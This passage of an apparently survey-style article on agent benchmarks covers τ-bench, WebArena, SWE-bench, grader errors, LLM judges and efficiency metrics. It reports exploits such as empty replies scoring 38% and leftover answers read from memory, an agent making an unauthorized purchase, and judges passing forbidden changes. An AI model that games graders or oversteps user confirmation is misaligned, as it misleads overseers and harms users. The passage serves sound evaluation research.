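Live access also allows an agent to affect people outside the test. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case from ordinary use in which OpenAI's agent Operator skipped the user confirmation step and made an unauthorized purchase. An agent that did this during a test on live websites would spend real money and leave a shop with an unwanted order.

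On a copied website, the same purchase would only change a database that the evaluator can restore. But Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a request limit built into WebArena's copied sites stopped some agents from completing their tasks. Copies also lack real-world disorder. Rabanser and colleagues note that deployed agents have to handle migrated databases and changed data formats, and they recommend environments that experimenters can alter.

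A frozen environment is clearly better for comparing two agents, because a difference between their results on the live web might only reflect the dates of the runs. But a frozen environment is weaker evidence about whether an agent will cope with next month's websites. A live test can help there, preferably with read-only access.

### A simulated customer and a written policy

Many jobs require an agent to get information from a person. τ-bench simulates this with a language model that plays a customer. The simulated customer receives a private instruction, and the agent receives a policy that the customer does not see.

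In one airline task, a customer wants to change the destination of her most recent booking from Los Angeles to San Francisco, on the same day. If that isn't possible, she wants the agent to cancel the booking and make a new one. The policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets and allows their cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. The simulated time is 3 p.m. on May 15, 2024. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket created at 6 p.m. the day before, 21 hours earlier, so it may not change the ticket but may cancel it and rebook. At the end, the grader compares the airline's database with the state that the correct actions would have produced.

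The simulated customer makes the conversation flexible, but it can also make mistakes, so a τ-bench score depends partly on the model that plays the customer. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a later version of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, uses an LLM judge to assign each mistake to the agent or the customer. The customer may contradict its instructions or invent details such as a postal code. If it gives the wrong postal code, an agent that follows the policy can still leave the database in the wrong state.

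According to the wiki article *Τ bench*, the 2025 version, τ²-bench, added a telecom setting in which the customer can also operate tools. The March 2026 version, τ³-bench, added spoken conversations, a banking setting and corrected tasks.

### Starting every episode from the same state

An agent's actions can change a site in ways that invalidate later tasks, so WebArena packages its sites in containers and supplies scripts that return them to a fixed starting state. One task asks when the user last bought shampoo. If an agent bought some in an earlier episode and nobody restored the shop's database, the stored answer is now wrong. Another task is to delete a scammer's reviews, which an agent cannot do if an earlier agent has already deleted them. The live web cannot be reset this way, so an agent's posts and purchases may still be there when the next episode begins.

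Besides restoring the visible data, a benchmark may also need to clear data left in memory. Zhu and colleagues describe a fault in KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write programs for graphics processors. The software did not clear the correct answers from the processor's memory, so an agent's program could read them. They recommend removing all leftover data before each task and freezing the whole set-up when the benchmark is released.

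### Current scores

The table compares early results with more recent ones. The recent figures for WebArena, OSWorld and GAIA come from the 2026 AI Index, an annual report on AI, as reported by the software company Adaline. GAIA's early result comes from LLM Agents Survey's *Evaluation & Benchmarks*. The recent τ-bench result comes from the *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard, and covers only the airline tasks without known faults.

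| Benchmark | Tasks | Early result | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | 14.4% (GPT-4, 2023) | 74.3% |
| OSWorld | 369 | – | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench | 500 in the Verified version | 2.0% (Claude 2, 2023, before the Verified version) | Over 80% |
| GAIA | 165 in the validation set | About 15% (GPT-4 with plugins) | 74.5% |
| τ-bench, airline | 50 originally, 26 in the cleaned set | 35% (GPT-4o, all 50 tasks) | 83.1% (cleaned set) |

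People scored 78.2% on WebArena and 92% on GAIA. Most of the recent figures date from early or mid-2026, so the strongest current models probably score higher.

Researchers now often use revised versions of WebArena and OSWorld. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, succeeded in 44.1% of the analysed episodes on WebArena-Verified, about three times GPT-4's rate on the original in 2023. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another small open model, succeeded in 59.0% of those on OSWorld-Verified. OSWorld 2.0 is meant to be much harder. According to *Beyond Task Success* (2026), the tasks last around an hour, and new messages arrive while the agent works.

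### The checklist study

Zhu and colleagues turned the conditions of task validity and outcome validity into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They reviewed 17 benchmarks that leading AI developers used or that had won academic awards, along with the faults that other researchers had documented and the available evaluation software. They also drew on their own experience building benchmarks.

The checklist has ten items on task validity. For example, an automatic solver should show that each task is possible, and the agent should not have access to the answers. Other items cover graders, and 13 cover reporting, including whether the developers disclose known weaknesses and compare agents with simple baselines. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks, including all five described above. A benchmark earned one point for each item it satisfied. When they found a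 problem, they ran an experiment to measure its effect on scores.

Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had limitations in their reporting. Eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

Zhu and colleagues chose these benchmarks for their popularity and variety, so the totals don't show how common flaws are in agent benchmarks generally. The totals also count small and large flaws equally. Grading problems in WebArena raised scores by at most 5.2 percentage points, while an agent that did nothing gained 38 points from a single weakness in τ-bench.

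### How an agent that did nothing scored 38%

Some τ-bench customers ask for things that the policy forbids. If the customer in the earlier example had booked her basic economy ticket three days ago, the agent could not change or cancel it. The agent should then look up the reservation, apply the policy and refuse, leaving the database unchanged.

For some requests, the grader checks only that the database is unchanged, so an agent that returns an empty response passes without looking up the reservation or reading the policy. Zhu and colleagues found that these requests make up 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50). An agent that always returns an empty response therefore scores higher on the airline tasks than the GPT-4o agent, whose published score is 35%.

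An agent's total score does not show how many of its passes came from impossible requests. Suppose two agents each pass 25 of the 50 airline tasks, for a score of 50%. One passes all 19 impossible requests and 6 of the 31 possible ones, a success rate of 19% on requests that require a change. The other passes 6 impossible requests and 19 possible ones, a rate of 61%. It would be wrong to subtract the 38 points available from impossible requests from every agent's score, because a good agent earns those points by refusing properly.

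SWE-bench accepts a task only if its test fails before any work begins. The same check would remove every τ-bench task that the agent should refuse. But refusing is an important part of customer service, so τ-bench should keep these tasks. A designer could pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical one that the policy allows, and give credit only for handling both correctly. An agent that does nothing would then score zero. Running such an agent before release would also have revealed, with almost no effort, that it passes the original tasks.

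### Faulty tasks in the airline set

Other τ-bench tasks had wrong answer keys. For *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the airline and retail tasks by hand. In one retail task, the key exchanged an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different option. In an airline task, the key issued a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither.

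At least three airline tasks had an empty answer key, even though the correct solution was to cancel, change or book a flight. As a result, an agent passed if it did nothing and failed if it solved the task correctly.

Cuadron and colleagues also judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. In one task, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faults limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks.

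They then corrected the answers, clarified the instructions and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

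GPT-5 moved from last place to first on the airline tasks. It may have followed the written policy more strictly than the other two models, in which case the faulty answers would have lowered its score the most. Correcting the answers explains only part of the increases, because clearer instructions also make the tasks easier.

Rabanser and colleagues dealt with the same faults by leaving out 24 of the 50 airline tasks, which they count as containing errors based on the review by Cuadron and colleagues. The highest accuracy on the leaderboard is 83.1% for the remaining 26 tasks, compared with 58.8% for all 50 on Princeton HAL's page for the original set. The 26 sound tasks make up 52% of the original set, so an agent that scored 58.8% must have passed some of the faulty ones. The agents' confidence ratings were also more accurate on the cleaned set. An agent that correctly solves a task and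 is sure of it looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Removing tasks avoids having to agree on new answers, but it leaves so few that each is worth almost four percentage points. Correcting the tasks keeps all 50, but the new answers depend on one team's reading of the policy.

### Coverage

Even a set of flawless tasks may test only a small part of what an agent has to do. Coverage is the extent to which a benchmark samples the range of possible tasks. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) measure it through tool sequences, the ordered lists of tools that solve each task. If 20 airline tasks all require the agent to look up a customer, look up a reservation and cancel it, they add little coverage, however different the customers' stories are.

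Authors usually write a story first and then work out which tools it requires. Keren and colleagues reverse the order. Their method, TASTE, starts by generating tool sequences with a simple statistical model that picks each tool based on the few before it:

P(next tool | recent tools) ∝ (S⁺ / (S⁻)^λ)^T

S⁺ is the share of cases in which the tool followed those recent tools in plausible sequences, and S⁻ is the same share for implausible ones. λ sets the weight of the implausible examples, and T controls how strongly the model favours high ratios. A language model judges whether each new sequence could solve a realistic request, and its verdict updates the counts.

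For example, suppose that after a cancellation, "book a flight" comes next in 80% of plausible sequences and 20% of implausible ones. "Change the flight" comes next in 2% and 60%. With λ and T both set to 1, the ratios are 4 and 0.033, so the model picks a new booking 120 times as often as a change to the flight it has just cancelled. (These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out a small correction for rare combinations.)

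TASTE generates 2,000 tool sequences for each setting, groups similar ones and takes the most central sequence from each group. It measures the distance between two sequences by the edits needed to turn one into the other. Replacing a search for direct flights with a search for one-stop flights adds 0.33 to the distance, because the tools do nearly the same thing. Replacing a tool that changes data with an unrelated one that also changes data adds 0.66. Adding a step, removing one or replacing a lookup with a tool that changes data adds 1.

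A language model then writes a customer's story and the necessary database records for each selected sequence. To check that the task is solvable, another agent attempts it when given the correct tool calls in shuffled order, with some details missing. Finally, TASTE makes the task harder with a vaguer, less cooperative customer and misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

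Keren and colleagues used this method to build τᶜ-bench, which has 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks. It has more than twice as many different tool combinations as τ²-bench, and the average distance between sequences is up to 124% greater. Gemini-3-Flash scored between 82% and 94% on τ²-bench but between 28% and 61% on the new tasks.

The drop shows that a nearly perfect score on τ²-bench left a lot untested, but not how much of the drop is due to coverage. TASTE also made the customers less helpful and the databases more confusing, which would have lowered scores on the old tool sequences too. Some of the new tasks may also be faulty. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), another benchmark with generated customer-service tasks, people reviewed all 580 tasks after automatic checks and found 101 that needed correction.

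Tool sequences also measure coverage incompletely. An agent that properly refuses a request usually makes only lookups, so requests that break quite different rules can have the same sequence. By this measure they are near-duplicates, even though an agent might apply one rule correctly and not the other. A customer service benchmark would also need to count how many of the policy's rules its tasks test.

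## How success is judged

After each episode, a grader has to decide whether the agent solved the task, and it can be wrong in two ways. A *false pass* records success for a task the agent did not solve. A *false failure* records failure for a task it did solve. To measure these errors, researchers ask people to review a sample of episodes and compare their verdicts with the grader's. They usually report two figures:

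precision = correct passes / all passes

recall = correct passes / all episodes in which the agent solved the task

False passes lower precision and false failures lower recall. Readers need both figures, because a grader that passes every episode has 100% recall.

Agent benchmarks mostly use four kinds of grader. One compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, another runs tests on code the agent wrote, a third compares the final state of the environment with a reference state, and the fourth uses a language model to judge success. A benchmark can combine them, as WebArena does.

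### Matching text

*WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of tedious web tasks that uses WebArena's grading method, defines three ways to check an answer. An exact match requires the response to be identical to the stored answer. An inclusion check passes any response that contains the stored answer. A fuzzy match uses a language model to judge whether the two texts mean the same thing.

Suppose the question is how many orders a shop received in May, and the stored answer is "12". An exact match fails an agent that replies "12 orders" or "twelve". A plain inclusion check passes "12 orders", but it also passes "112 orders", "anything but 12" and a list of every number from 1 to 200.

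Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's inclusion check ignored irrelevant material in this way. They also found that the language model used for its fuzzy match accepted an empty reply as equivalent to "N/A", the stored answer for impossible requests, such as one for the phone number of a shop that doesn't publish it. Together, these faults raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. In τ-bench, 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks check whether the reply contains specific text from the database, so an agent that pastes the whole database into its reply passes them.

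Text matching also causes false failures. In one WebArena task, an agent correctly listed the five of the top ten posts in a books forum that recommended a single book, but the grader marked the answer wrong. Stating the required format in the task helps. A looser check would also help, but it would accept more wrong answers.

### Running tests

Many different programs can solve the same problem, so benchmarks for coding agents judge a solution by running it. SWE-bench uses two groups of tests that the agent can't see. The first group fails on the original code and must pass after the agent's change (its *patch*). The second group covers features that already worked and must keep passing.

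These tests miss a wrong patch if they never run the part that is wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote tests for code that the original tests didn't reach, then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

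KernelBench compares an agent's program with a reference program on random inputs, which must vary enough to expose mistakes. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If all the random inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero passes. KernelBench varied the numbers but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

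Tests can also be too strict, because programmers write them to confirm one particular fix. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes an issue in which a date-selection form crashes if someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", a value that appears nowhere in the issue. A fix that returned the submitted date, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

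Aggarwal and Hu asked two language models to identify overly strict tests. On tasks classified from earlier evidence, the models flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On average, the 30 leading agents solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

That gap may exist only because the flagged tasks are harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests and regraded 2,186 failed patches. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass on the original fix. Of these patches, 61% now passed. Some were probably still wrong, because any weaker test lets more patches through. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of those they inspected had missed a related case.

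If all the newly passing patches were correct, each leading agent would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. Offsetting this gain against the 16.6 points that the top agent lost under stronger tests would not make the original score accurate, because the errors concern different patches and each correction changed the ranking.

Custom checking programs have similar problems. *Veritas* (2026) audits Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks that each have their own grading program. Test submissions confirmed that the graders for 27 tasks accepted wrong work or rejected correct work. The audit's wider list of findings includes 91 flaws that made a grader too lenient and 29 that made one too strict. One grader searched the agent's analysis script for five text patterns, and a single line of code that never runs could match all five.

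Repairing tests takes a lot of work. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned set of 642 coding tasks, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults. They checked each repair by blind re-implementation, which can show whether the tests accept a solution written independently of the original.

### Comparing the final state

When an agent changes a database or a computer, the grader can inspect the result and ignore what the agent says. τ-bench checks its database, and OSWorld checks files, settings and the state of applications.

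Comparing the agent's final state with a reference works well when only one final state is correct. Often several are, and a reference that omits some of them will cause false failures. A grader can also pass failed attempts if it checks too little. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend accepting every state that a successful agent could reach, and checking that the agent didn't change anything it should have left alone.

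A grader that looks for traces of an action can also count a failed attempt as a success. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent uses a SLEEP command to make the database pause and gets information from the delay. The grader searched the database log for that command, but the command could appear there without running. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw raised scores by 32.5 percentage points.

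The final state doesn't show everything an agent did. *NFTBench* (2026) tests agents on transactions with digital ownership tokens. Grading only the final state passed 63 of 3,195 episodes that the full grader rejected. In 43 of the 63, the agent had granted an approval that the task forbade, and the final-state check did not look for it. This changed scores by at most 3.1 percentage points, but someone who gives an agent access to valuable property would want to know about those approvals.

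### How many recorded failures are wrong?

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and found that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. The benchmarks include VisualWebArena, whose tasks require the agent to interpret images; WorkArena, which uses business software; and AssistantBench, which consists of questions about the live web.

| Benchmark | Failures examined | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
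|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Two language models reviewed every trajectory. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed. The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and the samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. On the 104 trajectories that all of them reviewed, one model judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one group of people judged 20.2% wrong.

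*AgentRewardBench* (2025), which compares graders with expert reviewers, reports a recall of 55.9% for the official graders of web benchmarks, meaning that they failed 44% of successful episodes. This can be consistent with the 10.7% of failures that Dong and colleagues attribute to graders, because the first figure is a share of successes and the second a share of failures. If agents truly solve 20 tasks in 100, a grader that fails 44% of the successes produces about nine false failures. Alongside nearly 80 real failures, those nine make up roughly 10% of all recorded failures.

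By the same arithmetic, the share of recorded failures that are wrong should rise as agents improve. Suppose the grader always rejects correct work on five of a benchmark's 100 tasks. An agent that solves 95 tasks, including those five, scores 90, and half of its ten recorded failures are wrong. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, which Aggarwal and Hu cite, fits this pattern. Of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct work. Near the top of a leaderboard, the remaining failures may therefore be due more to grading errors than to agents' mistakes.

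Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their audit can't show how many passes were wrong. It also doesn't cover every cause of false failures. Liu found, for example, that some graders never run.

### Asking a language model

A written summary or a reply to a customer has no single correct text and may leave no state to compare, so evaluators often give the transcript to a language model, called an *LLM judge*, and ask it whether the agent succeeded. The judge can accept an unexpected solution that a fixed check would reject, but it can also pass an agent that confidently describes work it never did.

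In AgentRewardBench, no judge had a precision above 70%, so experts considered at least 30% of the episodes that each judge passed to be failures. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports higher precision for a newer model, o4-mini, on the same data. The table compares o4-mini with the official graders, in percent.

| Benchmark | Official grader, precision | Official grader, recall | o4-mini, precision | o4-mini, recall |
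|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 79.0 | 53.8 | 81.2 | 58.0 |
| VisualWebArena | 85.2 | 58.2 | 74.5 | 51.9 |
| WorkArena | 100.0 | 91.9 | 100.0 | 54.1 |
| WorkArena++ | 83.3 | 38.5 | 90.0 | 17.3 |
| AssistantBench | 25.0 | 12.5 | 100.0 | 25.0 |
| Overall | 83.8 | 55.9 | 82.0 | 47.8 |

Whether an official grader or an LLM judge is more accurate depends on the benchmark. WorkArena's official grader is nearly perfect, and Dong and colleagues likewise found no wrong verdicts from it in their sample. AssistantBench's official grader is very poor, so an LLM judge is an improvement there. Overall, o4-mini as a judge is about as precise as the official graders but misses slightly more successes.

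The question the judge must answer also matters. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, divides each task into short true-or-false statements. Its judge agreed with human reviewers on 89.9% of these statements. This is a good result, but only for single statements. If a task had ten of them and disagreements were independent, the judge would agree with reviewers on all ten only about 34% of the time (0.899¹⁰).

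### One set of episodes, four graders

The most detailed comparison comes from Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. Im ran two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench. Each model attempted every task three times under each of four safety arrangements, for a total of 2,160 episodes. Four graders then scored them all:

- The benchmark's own grader compared the final database and required actions with the stored solution.
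- An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the customer's instructions and the transcript.
- The same judge read them again, this time with the company's policy.
- A simple rule checked whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. An episode passed if the answers were both yes or both no.

In one episode, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation. The policy does not allow the cancellation, but the agent makes it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The judge passes the episode. The benchmark's grader fails it because the database is wrong, and the rule fails it because the task called for no change and the agent made one.

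The judge scored each episode twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's grader on only 56.2% of episodes. The counts below, derived from Im's totals, show where the two disagreed.

| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's grader passed | 1,136 | 17 |
| Benchmark's grader failed | 929 | 78 |

The judge passed almost every episode. A program that passed every episode without reading it would have agreed with the benchmark's grader 53.4% of the time, only slightly less often than the judge did, and with itself 100% of the time. The judge's high self-agreement means that random variation is not the main source of error, but it could still be making the same mistake every time. Because its verdicts rarely change, a majority vote over repeated runs would barely change the results.

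To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing the graders' verdicts. They recorded whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it unchanged. The next table shows the results on these episodes, including a repeat with the stronger model GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges read the full transcripts. The agreement figures are weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes.

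| Grader | Agreement with people on task success | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's grader | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |

In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent changed the database in a task that called for no change. GPT-4.1-mini passed 10 of them when it read full transcripts and all 11 when it read shortened ones. The rule caught all 11 without calling a model, but this is weak evidence in its favour, because it checks for the same condition Im used to identify these episodes. The more important result is that the judges missed so many of these errors, even when they were given the policy.

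The rule works only if someone specifies in advance whether each task calls for a change. It checks whether the agent changed something, not whether it booked the right flight. People found 53 episodes with a wrong decision about changing the database, and the rule caught 24 of them. In most of the others, the agent made a necessary change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. When the right response is to refuse, the rule would also pass an agent that does nothing.

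GPT-5.6 Sol was a better judge than GPT-4.1-mini only when it did not have the policy. Given the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes as failures. The policy made it stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad ones. The evidence covers only two customer-service settings and judges from one company, so other models may react differently.

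None of the four original graders measured policy compliance well. Answering "compliant" for every episode would have matched the human labels 68.8% of the time, and all four graders did slightly worse. The two people agreed on only 74% of the episodes, even after discussing the criteria, and their agreement beyond chance was low. An agent can also break policy and still reach the correct final database state. Im cites another study of the airline tasks, in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy although the final state was correct.

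### What the judge can see

A judge can only use the evidence it receives. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from their trajectories, one of their two models found 8 cases of wrongly rejected work, down from 14, and the other found 6, down from 10.

Im found a similar problem in a model that checked proposed database changes before they took effect. In one retail episode, the model repeatedly blocked a legitimate change because it could not confirm the order's status. The status was in the record but began at character 950, and the software passed on only the first 800 characters of each message. Forbidden changes occurred in 11.1% of episodes without the safety checks, and the checks did not significantly reduce them.

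One solution is to let the judge gather its own evidence. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that receive a fixed set of evidence from those that run their own checks, such as opening a file to see whether it exists. *VeriCUA* (2026) applies the second approach to computer tasks. On OSWorld, its verifier passed 28 episodes that the official grader had failed, and the official grader was wrong in about 18 of them. Using the official verdicts as ground truth would have counted those 18 as errors by the verifier.

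If an evaluator knows how often a judge errs, a correction seems straightforward. Let s be the true success rate, p the share of failed episodes that the judge passes, and f the share of successful episodes that it fails. Then

recorded rate = s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × p

With p and f both at 10%, an agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time scores 74%, and one that succeeds 20% of the time scores 26%. The errors shrink the gap between them from 60 points to 48. Solving the equation for s recovers the true rates:

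s = (recorded rate − p) / (1 − f − p)

This correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate for both agents. Suppose the weaker agent writes persuasive closing messages, so the judge passes 30% of its failures. Its recorded rate is 42%, which the correction changes to 40%, twice the true rate. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that evaluators generally can't apply a judge's error rates for one agent to another. It recommends having people check a random sample as the evaluation proceeds, and reporting a range of possible ranks when the evidence doesn't settle the order. The argument is mathematical and has not yet been tested on real agents, but Im's results show how much a judge's errors can change with the model and the prompt.

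### Credit for partial progress

All these graders can return a pass or fail. On hard tasks, nearly every agent may then score close to zero. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a *progress rate* to tell such agents apart. It compares each state the agent reaches with the goal and keeps the best match so far.

For tasks such as editing a table, the grader can measure directly how similar the current state s is to the goal g. The progress rate after step t is

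rₜ = max f(sᵢ, g), over all steps i from 0 to t

where f lies between 0 and 1. For other tasks, people divide the goal into K subgoals, and f is 1 if the state meets a subgoal and 0 if it does not:

rₜ = max [f(sᵢ, g₁) + … + f(sᵢ, g_K)] / K, over all steps i from 0 to t

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with the task of putting a clean bowl in the fridge, which has four subgoals.

| Action | Subgoal reached | Progress rate | Success |
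|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the countertop | Find the bowl | 0.25 | 0 |
| Pick up the bowl | Pick up the bowl | 0.50 | 0 |
| Go to the sink | None | 0.50 | 0 |
| Clean the bowl | Clean the bowl | 0.75 | 0 |
| Put the bowl in the fridge | Put it in the fridge | 1.00 | 1 |

The rate never falls, so an agent that picks up the bowl and then wanders around the kitchen keeps its 0.50.

To test the progress rate, four of the researchers rated the progress made in 60 trajectories from each of eight kinds of task, without seeing the automatic scores. Their average ratings had a correlation above 0.95 with the progress rate for every kind of task. This shows that the progress rate matches the researchers' idea of progress, but not that users would value progress in the same way.

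The progress rate can show differences between agents that are hard to see in the success rate. The models Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b succeeded on 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. A developer improving a weak agent can use such differences to see whether a change helps before the agent completes any tasks.

In web shopping, however, agents can have similar progress rates but very different success rates. GPT-4 succeeded on 39.0% of the shopping tasks and Mistral-7b on 13.9%, yet their progress rates were 76.5% and 68.2%. An agent can earn most of the credit by finding a product that meets most of the requirements, even if the shopper would probably return it, such as a men's leather jacket instead of a women's one.

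Partial credit makes sense when someone could use or finish the partial result. If an agent fills in half of a spreadsheet correctly, a person can complete the rest. But suppose an airline customer wants to cancel a ticket and book another flight for the same day. If the task has three equally weighted subgoals (finding the reservation, cancelling it and booking the new flight), an agent that stops after the cancellation would earn 0.67. The customer would have no ticket, which is worse than if the agent had done nothing. A benchmark for such tasks should use the success rate as its main result and use progress scores to diagnose failures.

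The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress rate than CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but a lower success rate (7.6% against 10.0%), partly because it often failed to declare that it had finished. Ma and colleagues see it as an advantage that the progress rate is less sensitive to this kind of failure. That is reasonable for someone studying the model's abilities, but a user who needs a finished result would prefer the smaller model.

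Writing subgoals by hand is slow and assumes a fixed route through the task. Ma and colleagues had to edit about 5% of their problems so that each had only one sequence of subgoals. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) describes a later method in which each subgoal is written as a note and an LLM judge decides whether the agent met it. This makes the measure easier to apply to conversations but introduces the judge's errors.

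A progress rate measures how far an agent got but not why it stopped. Dong and colleagues looked for the cause in the 122 failures they judged genuine. The most common cause, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing no results. Software can search for such loops with little computation, although it has to allow for pages that are still loading.

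### Matching a recorded path

Another way to give partial credit is to compare the agent's actions, step by step, with those of a person who completed the task. AgentBench does this for its web browsing tasks, using Mind2Web's recorded sessions, and the score is the share of steps that match.

This method is easy to run and repeat because it needs only the recordings, not a working website. But it accepts only the recorded route, even when other routes would also succeed. If the person looking for a jacket filtered the results by size and then by colour, an agent that filtered by colour first would reach the same list of products, yet both of its steps would count as wrong. Using the search box instead of a menu would also count as an error, even if it were faster.

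Step matching can also overstate an agent's ability. Because AgentBench replays the recorded pages in order, an agent that clicks the wrong link still sees the correct page at the next step and doesn't have to notice or recover from the mistake. On a real website, the same click might have led to the wrong product or submitted an unfinished form.

An agent can also have a high step score but a low rate of complete matches. If it matches each step 90% of the time and the steps are independent, it matches all of a seven-step path only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). This figure can differ from the success rate, because an agent that took a different route may also have reached the goal. To find out whether it did, an evaluator has to let the agent continue on a working copy of the site and check the result.

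## Plan efficiency: steps, tokens, time and money

An agent can be inefficient by taking unnecessary actions or by using too much computation to choose each one. Evaluators look for unnecessary actions by comparing the agent's path with a reference path. They measure computation by the tokens, time and money an episode uses.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on desktop tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took a similar number of turns per task, averaging 103 and 95. But Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six times as many tokens and cost about $72.40 per task, compared with $25.50 for GPT-5.5.

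The comparison also depends on what counts as a step. Both models could request several actions in one turn, and Claude Opus 4.8 made 482 tool calls per task, compared with 150 for GPT-5.5. With only one action per turn, Claude Opus 4.8 needed about 190 turns instead of 103, but its cost hardly changed ($76.10).

### Success weighted by path length

The standard measure of path efficiency comes from robot navigation. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed *success weighted by path length*, or SPL:

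SPL = [S₁ × l₁ / max(p₁, l₁) + … + S_N × l_N / max(p_N, l_N)] / N

For each of the N tasks, S is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, l is the length of the shortest path, and p is the length of the agent's path. For a software agent, path length can be measured in actions instead of metres. If the shortest path takes five actions and the agent succeeds in eight, the agent scores 5/8 = 0.625. If it fails, it scores 0, however short its path. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of agent metrics, still lists SPL as the usual measure for navigation.

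One number can't describe both success and efficiency. An agent that solves half its tasks by the shortest path has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that solves all of them by paths twice as long. Most users would prefer the second agent, so a report should give the success rate next to the SPL.

The measure also has known faults in its original field. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that a robot can turn in place without penalty, and that results are not comparable between task sets with different path lengths. One extra action lowers the score to 0.67 on a two-action task but only to 0.95 on a twenty-action task. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) objects that the shortest path is not always the fastest, because a robot may need to slow down for tight turns.

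In a building, a program can calculate the shortest path from a map, but for software tasks the reference path is usually one that a person found, and a shorter one may exist. If the person used five menu clicks where three actions would have been enough, an agent that copies the five clicks scores 1.0, although its true efficiency is 0.6. An agent that finds the three-action route also scores 1.0, because the formula caps the ratio.

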